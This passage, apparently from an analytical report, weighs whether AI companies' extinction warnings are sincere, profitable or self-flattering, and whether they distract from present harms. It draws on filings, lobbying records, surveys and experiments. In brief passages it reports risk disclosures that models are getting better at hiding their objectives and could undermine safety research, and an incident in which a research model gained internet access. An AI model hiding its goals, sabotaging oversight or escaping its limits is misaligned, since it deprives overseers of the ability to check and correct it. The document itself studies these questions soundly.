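Past alarms should still affect how seriously people take new ones, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose a company's researchers are equally likely to be careful, in which case their warnings about a model's abilities prove right 60 percent of the time, or careless, in which case 10 percent do. The chance that their first warning is right is then 35 percent. If it proves false, the chance that the second is right drops to about 25 percent. If the second proves right, the chance for a third rises to about 46 percent. Someone who counts GPT-2 as the false alarm and Mythos as the true one should therefore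 take a third warning more seriously than the first, even though one of the two earlier warnings was false.

This arithmetic assumes that the warnings are all of one kind. GPT-2 wrote about fires burning under water, so its harmlessness is very weak evidence about a model that can take over a company's network. The record is even less useful for judging warnings of extinction. Nobody alive can have seen a warning of human extinction come true, so every such warning people have heard was either wrong or hasn't come due. Suppose someone thinks Hubinger's 10 percent and a sceptic's 0.1 percent are equally likely to be the right estimate. If humanity survives the decade, that person should still give Hubinger's figure a 47 percent chance of having been right.

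Hubinger also said in his post that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and people can judge that claim sooner. If the company later says it has one, it can publish the plan, and outside researchers can check it for flaws.

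## Whether AI companies gain from warnings about AI

Jacob Coxon insisted that his warning about extinction was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. Critics accuse AI companies of different kinds of self-interest. Some think the companies don't believe their own warnings. Others think the warnings are sincere but help sell AI, or that they appeal to people who like to think their work will decide the fate of the world. These accusations predict different behaviour, so we can check them separately.

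### Lying, profiting and feeling important

In *Capitalist Unrealism*, Katch calls Anthropic's warnings a con. He says the company's ethical image consists mainly of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, issuing dire warnings about technology that Anthropic keeps producing.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI executives have found a new way to draw attention away from present harms, by talking about future ones. The older method dates from December 1953, when American cigarette executives met in New York and decided to respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. In early 2023, European legislators were negotiating a law on problems such as discrimination. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating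 the extinction statement and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had written for themselves. She later pushed to weaken much of the law.

Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives secretly planned this and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked. But the same European law also requires safety tests of the most powerful general models, which would be surprising if the warnings were a campaign to escape regulation.

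Cal Newport argues that AI companies are in the wrong whether or not their warnings are sincere. His *Dear AI Companies* summarises a June 2026 *New York Times* article in which he called the warnings "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious car makers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they must stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

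The comparison with Ford is incomplete because a company that stops selling a dangerous truck has dealt with that danger, while a company that stops building AI is still exposed to whatever its rivals build. This is the founders' usual reason for carrying on. In September Newport came closer to accusing the companies of fanaticism than of fraud, writing that the more he talked to sources connected to them, the more he thought that commitment to futurist ideas drove much of their irresponsible behaviour.

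Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that sincere warnings are profitable because AI companies need investors to believe they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end the human race. He says the warnings are part of the sale, "intentional or not". The newspaper columnist Brian Merchant, quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, similarly argued in 2023 that frightening customers does no harm to a company that sells fearsome power.

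Richard Seymour's essay in *Jacobin* is the best statement of the third accusation. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger mean what they say, and notes that people in technology have made such claims for years. Elon Musk, for instance, argued that climate change would not kill everyone but that AI could. Someone who believes this can also believe that no job matters more than building AI carefully. The historian David Brock, quoted in *AI Risks* (2023), calls such fears "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have.

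Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, combined the last two accusations in Undark after the extinction statement of May 2023. He knew and respected many of the signatories and thought most were sincere. But he thought that doomsaying "is great marketing", that it raised the status of people who work on AI, and that it cost them far less than fixing biased systems or using less energy would.

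| Question | If the warnings are insincere | If they are sincere but profitable | If they are sincere but flattering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which companies warn? | Any that would gain from it | Those whose customers or investors reward it | Those whose staff think their work is historic |
| When do they warn? | When they need money or face new laws | At any time, though profitable warnings spread further | At any time |
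| Do people with nothing to sell warn? | Seldom | Yes | Yes, if it makes them feel important |
| Do warners accept large losses? | No | Sometimes | Yes, if the loss adds to their standing |

### Most big technology companies play the danger down

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that AI could cause human extinction, and Musk has said so for more than a decade. The heads of most larger technology companies have not. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI or about it arriving fast. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models and has perhaps gained more from the boom than any other company. Its head, Jensen Huang, told *The New Yorker* that AI was no different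 from how microwaves work.

Zuckerberg apparently thought warnings about AI were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to meet him in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI.

Much of the AI industry has spent years contradicting the claim that AI could cause human extinction. That is good evidence against the idea that the whole industry chose fear as a strategy, and against Philip Ball's description of extinction as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

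Frightening talk could help some AI companies sell their products without helping others, because competing companies often advertise different things. Safety advocates sometimes overlook this when they take the argument further and say that if such talk sold AI, every company would use it. Volvo advertises safety and Ferrari advertises speed, and neither would gain by copying the other. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI, so it has little to gain from making anyone nervous. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which want software that won't embarrass them. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety "central to" Anthropic's brand. A reputation for worrying about AI also helps a company hire the many researchers who worry about it.

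Serazio's own research complicates his argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and helping people start businesses, with some commercials showing AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. In their advertising, AI companies seem to want the public to think of AI as helpful and harmless. If warnings of extinction help sell AI at all, they probably appeal more to investors, governments and potential employees than to people choosing an app.

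### Warnings and fundraising

Critics often point to the timing of these warnings. In January 2026, Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay on the dangers of AI. Seventeen days later, Anthropic raised $30 billion, as The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out. The article calls the essay a "pitch deck", because investors also hope to hear that this is the most consequential technology in history. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that on 1 June, Anthropic confidentially filed draft paperwork to sell shares to the public. Three days later it published a report, "When AI Builds Itself", that argued for being able to pause AI development.

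The timing of Amodei's best-known optimistic essay is evidence against this criticism. "Machines of Loving Grace" appeared in October 2024, when Anthropic was also looking for money. His January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", was also less gloomy than its critics suggest. In it, he tells readers to avoid "doomerism" and says he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail.

Anthropic raises money so often that some of its warnings are likely to come near a fundraising event by chance. In 2026, 183 days (3 × 61) fall within the 30 days before or after just three events: the February investment, the June draft and the public filing on 26 October, counting the days of the events themselves. A warning published on a random day that year would have an even chance of seeming timed to help raise money. To show a connection, a critic would have to count all the company's warnings and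 find that clearly more than half fell on those days. The New Republic describes one striking case, but a single case can't establish such a pattern.

Sam Altman's record gives the accusation of insincerity more support. In 2015, while co-founding OpenAI, he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, compare his writing from that year with his 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he listed worries such as privacy and disinformation but left out extinction. Two weeks later, he signed the extinction statement. In a September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age", the only specific harm he named was disruption to jobs.

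One cynical explanation is that Altman used fear to attract money and talent while OpenAI was a small non-profit, then dropped the warnings when investors and regulators began to find them inconvenient. He may also have changed his mind, or told each audience what it wanted to hear. But a critic who counts both loud and quiet warnings as marketing can no longer use their timing to test whether they are self-serving.

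Investors also had more ordinary reasons to buy. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. He found this growth disappointing for Anthropic, but most companies would be delighted to grow that much over several years. Fear may have added something to the price, but the continued rise in investment after warnings doesn't show how much.

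### What Anthropic told investors

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file an S-1, a document that describes its business and its risks. Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335. The S-1 for SpaceX, which Musk runs, had 38 pages of risks out of more than 250.

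In its S-1 filing, Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights three less familiar admissions. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine the work meant to detect it. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so the company may become worse at measuring whether they are safe. A catastrophe could cost so much that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

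Companies' risk disclosures to investors are poor evidence about anyone's sincerity. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious danger, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. A company that privately dismissed the risk of human extinction might still mention it if its own researchers kept raising it on television.

In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of extinction seriously, found Anthropic's S-1 much milder. He thinks it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of giving AI the right goals as fairly ordinary, and plays down how much the company would give up for safety. He thinks Anthropic wants a grand mission but also wants to sound like a normal company. If executives thought that fear of extinction attracted investors,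 they would have little reason to soften the warnings in a document written for investors.

But the S-1 also supports Serazio and Seymour. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Safety advocates fear almost nothing more than that process. Anthropic is therefore asking people to invest in the development it warns about. Ortutay suggests that the combination of huge risk and huge potential is in some ways the company's main selling point.

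*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggested in June that the governance pages of the S-1 would show how much weight Anthropic's case for a pause deserved. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual governance structure. The company has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors. On most other questions, the seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share.

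The New Republic argues that a company that tried to stop developing AI would face lawsuits from its investors. Anthropic's founders are better protected from such suits than most executives, so they can't easily blame shareholders if they carry on. But the company's structure doesn't oblige them to slow down. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that Anthropic says it won't slow its own development unless the rest of the industry does too. An offer to pause on that condition requires no sacrifice until everyone else accepts it. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* compares the June proposal to a plaintive cry from a committee room as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs approaches.

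### An admission that Anthropic made reluctantly

If Anthropic wanted to frighten people into investing, it should have been eager to announce that AI was speeding up its research, but its August 2026 risk report was cautious on this point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that report with a private version that METR was allowed to read. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its best estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

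METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models at the time was low, though it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

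The cautious wording of the public report is hard to explain if Anthropic's warnings are only advertising, since an advertiser would have rounded 1.97 up. But it doesn't show that Anthropic was being especially honest, because the company also had a reason to be cautious. General warnings about the industry do the company little harm, while admitting that its own models had reached a danger threshold could bring extra obligations under its safety policy and attention from regulators. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors in an amended S-1 that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

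Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's report doesn't settle what its motives are either, because a company would want to keep such information from rivals whether it feared a race or wanted to win one.

### Rules that suit the companies

Critics make two opposite accusations about regulation. The older one is that large AI companies want strict rules because small competitors couldn't afford to follow them. Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay illustrates this with the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. When the United States banned alcohol, Baptists supported the ban on principle, and bootleggers supported it because it let them charge more for illegal whisky. Andreessen casts safety advocates as the Baptists and some AI executives as the bootleggers. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, said the same year that some large companies were creating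 fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that governments should license the companies they trusted to train powerful AI. An article in The Conversation argued that this would help OpenAI, because competitors could already copy most of what it did. Emad Mostaque, who ran a company that gave its models away, called licences "a kinda moat", a barrier that keeps rivals out.

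The newer accusation is that companies talk about doom to avoid strict rules. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode argues that such talk scares lawmakers into passing laws that free the companies from oversight. Timnit Gebru and Kayser-Bril say much the same.

AI companies' lobbying since 2023 looks more like an attempt to escape oversight than an attempt to shut out competitors with expensive rules. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, even though it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and so would have exempted nearly all small competitors. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. OpenAI may have found licences attractive in 2023, but it soon stopped asking for them.

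Anthropic is the difficult case. It asked for changes to SB 1047, then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company of supporting oversight in public while opposing important parts of it, including enforcement before harm occurs, mandatory safety plans, independent agencies and protection for whistleblowers. The post also accuses Jack Clark, one of the founders, of falsely claiming that a New York bill called RAISE would hurt small companies, and Anthropic of quietly removing promises from its safety policy, including a promise to plan for pauses. Many people on the forum share Anthropic's fears about AI, so these accusations are hard to dismiss as hostility to warnings about AI.

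AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the dispute over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. In August 2025 Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped start the campaign group Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It supported candidates who wanted light national rules in place of stricter state ones. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. After the election, the news site Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well.

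Brockman spent money to prevent regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI spreads fear in order to get it. Anthropic may have made its gift because it wants safer AI, because it thinks that, as a carefully run company, it would suffer less under strict rules than its rivals would, or both.

### People who lost money or jobs

Many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares say they were warning against a race to build smarter-than-human machines years before today's AI companies existed. They told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Amodei against making AI models ever larger. They also mention Lina Khan, who in 2023, as head of the Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at perhaps 15 percent. The commission polices companies for fraud and unfair competition, so she is unlikely to have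 been trying to promote AI companies.

This is strong evidence that companies didn't invent the warnings, but weaker evidence against the accusation of self-importance. Yudkowsky gains no shares from a frightening forecast, but it has made him a leading figure in a movement for more than twenty years, and he and Soares wrote a bestselling book about it. Sceptics can gain in the same way, since exposing a fraud is at least as flattering as predicting a disaster, and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna have also written a book.

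Some insiders risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo put his OpenAI shares at risk when he left, and Coxon quit Anthropic before he had earned any shares. The Associated Press reported that in October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what the company called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. If the researchers' account is right, OpenAI does not welcome all warnings about its models.

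People seldom give up a fortune for a belief they don't hold, so these losses are good evidence that the belief is sincere, though not that it is true. Members of religious groups, for example, have sold their homes because they wrongly expected the world to end on a particular day.

Companies' sacrifices are harder to interpret. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. These pauses are real losses in a close race, but they followed accidents that had already alarmed governments, and a company that cared only about its reputation might have paused too.

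Spending on safety can be weak evidence of a company's sincerity for the same reason. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on safety research, and its reputation for safety brings in an extra $2 billion of profit from cautious customers. A company that didn't believe in the danger would still spend the money. If the reputation were worth only $200 million, the spending would be much better evidence, because an insincere company would be $800 million better off without it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) notes that Anthropic calls the returns on its safety investments unclear, so outsiders can't tell which case applies to it.

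Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons looks more expensive. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled it a security risk. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that other customers may delay or abandon purchases as a result. The refusal shows that the company will sometimes risk money for a principle, though this one concerned how governments use AI, not whether AI will kill everyone.

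Gary Marcus thinks the warnings may have made that dispute worse. In his view, people who kept saying chatbots would change the world helped persuade the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that he couldn't let a company refuse him. If he is right, the warnings lost Anthropic some business as well as bringing it some.

The evidence is strongest against the accusation that the warnings are simply lies, because many people believed them before anyone could profit from them, and many have suffered for voicing them. Altman's warnings may be an exception. Sincere warnings probably help some companies, Anthropic most of all, but how much is unknown. The accusation of self-importance is the hardest to test, because nearly anything a person does about a great danger could make that person feel important.

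### What a motive can prove

Some critics explain AI companies' warnings about AI as marketing. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that whether talk of danger is profitable may tell us how far to trust chief executives, but has no bearing on how a very intelligent machine would behave. Similarly, a locksmith's interest in frightening people about burglars is a good reason to check the burglary figures before buying a new lock, but it doesn't change how many burglaries there are.

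A calculation with invented numbers shows how far an argument from motive can go. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. An expert with nothing to gain would warn you 80 percent of the time if it were dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. If that expert warns you, your estimate should rise to about 31 percent:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

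Now suppose that the warning comes from the company's salesman, who would give it 80 percent of the time whether or not the model was dangerous. His warning isn't evidence either way, so your estimate stays at 10 percent. To lower it, a critic would need evidence that the model is safe, or a reason to think that salesmen warn more often about harmless models than about dangerous ones.

A writer in The Point's *Dispatches from the present* concludes that disaster must be more likely than it had seemed, because it is hard to attribute the biases suspected in others to a particular person who warns of it. This is sensible, but it also means that the writer should give little weight to people who do have those biases, however many of them there are.

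Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to set motives aside and judge the arguments about AI. But few people can assess a technical argument about how a trained model acquires goals, so most have to decide whom to trust, and it is reasonable to consider a speaker's interests. Those interests matter least when outsiders can test a claim themselves, as the British AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos, and most when the company keeps the evidence to itself. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic can't see most of what persuaded METR, so it is important that METR accepted no payment for the work and that Anthropic chose what to remove.

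## Who believes the warnings, and whether they distract from present harms

Doubts about AI executives' motives matter less if many people with no AI products to sell have the same fears. In surveys, a large share of AI researchers and of the public take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, although few researchers call extinction their greatest worry.

### What AI researchers believe

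The estimates that journalists quote most often come from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

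The typical answer was lower. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered a version of the question that asked for the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent. The mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave much larger figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, says the question had four wordings. The median was 5 percent for most of them and 10 percent for one.

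Many of these researchers were hopeful as well as afraid. In another question, 2,704 of them divided 100 percent among five possible long-run results of machines that outperform people at every task. On average they gave 23 percent to "extremely good" and 9 percent to "extremely bad", according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. This partly supports the critics' view that hope and fear about AI go together. But they were answering on the assumption that such machines would exist, so their answers don't show that they thought the machines were close.

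The dates researchers gave depended heavily on how AI Impacts asked the question. Their median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but it was 2116 when the question was about every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no worked-out forecast.

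The forecast date for tasks has been moving closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the project's first survey put it at 2061. The newest results, from a 2024 survey, are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and their headline describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought".

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London think these are the wrong questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) objects that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and gives them no chance to describe the risk in their own terms. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers. Only 7.6 percent began the questionnaire, and the team analysed 4,260 completed ones. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

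| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

More researchers were worried about hype than about extinction, but this is compatible with the 5 percent median from AI Impacts. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance can take that risk seriously and still reasonably worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The categories also overlap. Some people who feared malicious use may have been thinking of biological weapons, and those who wrote about control may have been thinking of extinction.

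O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. That goes further than their question allows, because you can't tell what people think is possible from what worries them most. They also mention a smaller survey with a more direct question, in which 76 percent of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This supports the overestimate claim and comes from people who know the field, but they answered before the mathematical results of 2026, and someone can doubt current methods while expecting better ones.

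Low response rates are a problem for all these surveys, since people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. Grace and colleagues looked for this bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. In extreme cases, the effect can be large. Before a public event at Harvard on the dangers of AI, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and the mean answer was 50.5 percent.

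### Whether the belief is confined to AI companies

In the London survey, 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. AI Impacts recruited people based on their publications, regardless of employer. Serious concern about extinction is therefore not limited to people who own shares in AI companies.

Belief that AI will soon improve itself explosively seems stronger inside the companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth. Company staff may be less sceptical because they see unreleased systems, or because companies attract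 people who already expect such growth, and 25 interviews can't separate the two explanations.

Opinion may have hardened since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. That would be an odd wish for people promoting the industry. They may not all fear extinction, though, because people have many reasons to want a slower pace.

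Experts differ widely in which AI risks worry them most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8 percent of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). These risks are hard to sort into present harms and future catastrophes, since AI already helps people carry out cyberattacks and may later help them carry out much worse ones.

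Even experts may mean different things by "catastrophic risk". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, asked for the most common misconception about it. One respondent answered that the current approach doesn't lead to general AI. Another complained that people wrongly assume the warnings are only about language models.

### What the public believes

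Ordinary Americans sound more frightened than the researchers. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent said the same about humans losing control of AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful.

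Answers to such questions change easily with how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for the odds in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. The YouGov poll shows that most Americans are willing to call an AI catastrophe likely, but it probably doesn't show that most of them have a settled estimate of the risk.

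Experts and the public disagree much more about AI's benefits than about its harms. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, against 17 percent of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers in their study with British polling from 2023 and found that only 9 percent of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28 percent of the British public. Yet both groups chose the same three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

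People who call extinction likely when a pollster asks about it may still be concerned about everyday harms. This is some evidence on whether the warnings distract from present harms.

### How a warning could distract

Critics argue that warnings about extinction distract from present harms because newspapers have limited space, foundations have limited money, and legislatures have limited time. If extinction risk gets more of these, false arrests and biased software may get less. A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made this complaint in its title, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

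Warnings about extinction may not draw attention away from present harms. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström 2024) describes two possibilities. If the total attention people give to AI is fixed, more for extinction means less for bias. But alarm about extinction might also make people more interested in AI's effects generally, and some of that interest could reach bias. In the first case, a newspaper might run an extinction story in place of one about face recognition. In the second, the extinction story might be so popular that the editor hires a full-time AI reporter, who then investigates face recognition.

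The argument that attention is limited also applies to the critics. In Hendrix (2026), *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, the political scientist Jascha Bareis points out that criticising hype also uses up attention that older social problems need. In the same conversation, the journalist Marché Arends asks whether reporters should be covering migration or the climate instead. If attention is fixed, a book exposing AI hype competes with those subjects just as a book about extinction competes with one about biased software.

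Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the distraction claim out as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves.
- It lets companies turn public discussion towards the future.
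- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find both premises weak. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and that executives dominate policy debates because they are rich and powerful, as they did in the tobacco and energy industries. Even if all four effects were real, the warnings wouldn't necessarily distract from present harms, because more money and interest could support work on both those harms and extinction risk. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from training data helps with a present harm but might do nothing to prevent extinction.

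The paper goes too far in saying there is no evidence that talk of extinction increased investment. Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind and Anthropic at least partly because he feared AI, so in those cases fear did help fund the technology. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause. His affiliation doesn't make the argument wrong, but critics who distrust the institute will want to check it for themselves.

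Häggström, who says he sympathizes with the safety side, had expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that such demands came overwhelmingly from people who work on present harms. He offers some psychological explanations, including a habit of mocking science fiction, but the two camps' beliefs explain the difference well enough. Safety advocates generally accept that biased software exists, while many present-harms critics think there is no extinction risk and so consider any attention to it wasted.

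Häggström also accuses Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres of making the quarrel worse by cutting short a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton. They quoted him as saying that being replaced by smarter machines was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but left out the end of the sentence, where he said that bias needed to be confronted urgently.

The objection that the warnings distract from present harms therefore depends partly on the claim that they overestimate AI. If the chance of extinction is negligible, even a small distraction does harm and brings no benefit. If it is 5 percent, people who care about present harms should be willing to accept some distraction, because extinction would also kill the people who suffer those harms.

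### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) describes their three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans.

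Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions about one topic: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

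The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from the immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with those of people who read nothing. The last column gives the p-value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. A difference is conventionally considered statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

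| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
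| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven ratings went up. The exception, the impact rating in the second experiment, is the only sign of distraction. It just missed the threshold for statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The published figures suggest that the true change in the third experiment was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so any distraction of this kind was small. People in all groups also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

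These experiments are a good test of whether one alarming article makes readers forget about bias or lost jobs, and they provide strong evidence against that idea. They are much weaker evidence about scarce attention, because a participant can rate every danger ten out of ten, while an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed sum to give away can't give every danger top priority.

The participants also read only five headlines and answered right away. By 2024 most of them, including those in the group that read nothing, had lived through a year of news about AI and extinction. If that news had already changed their priorities, the experiments couldn't have detected it.

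Safety advocates have sometimes overstated the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Gilardi was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual readers, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

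### Money and laws

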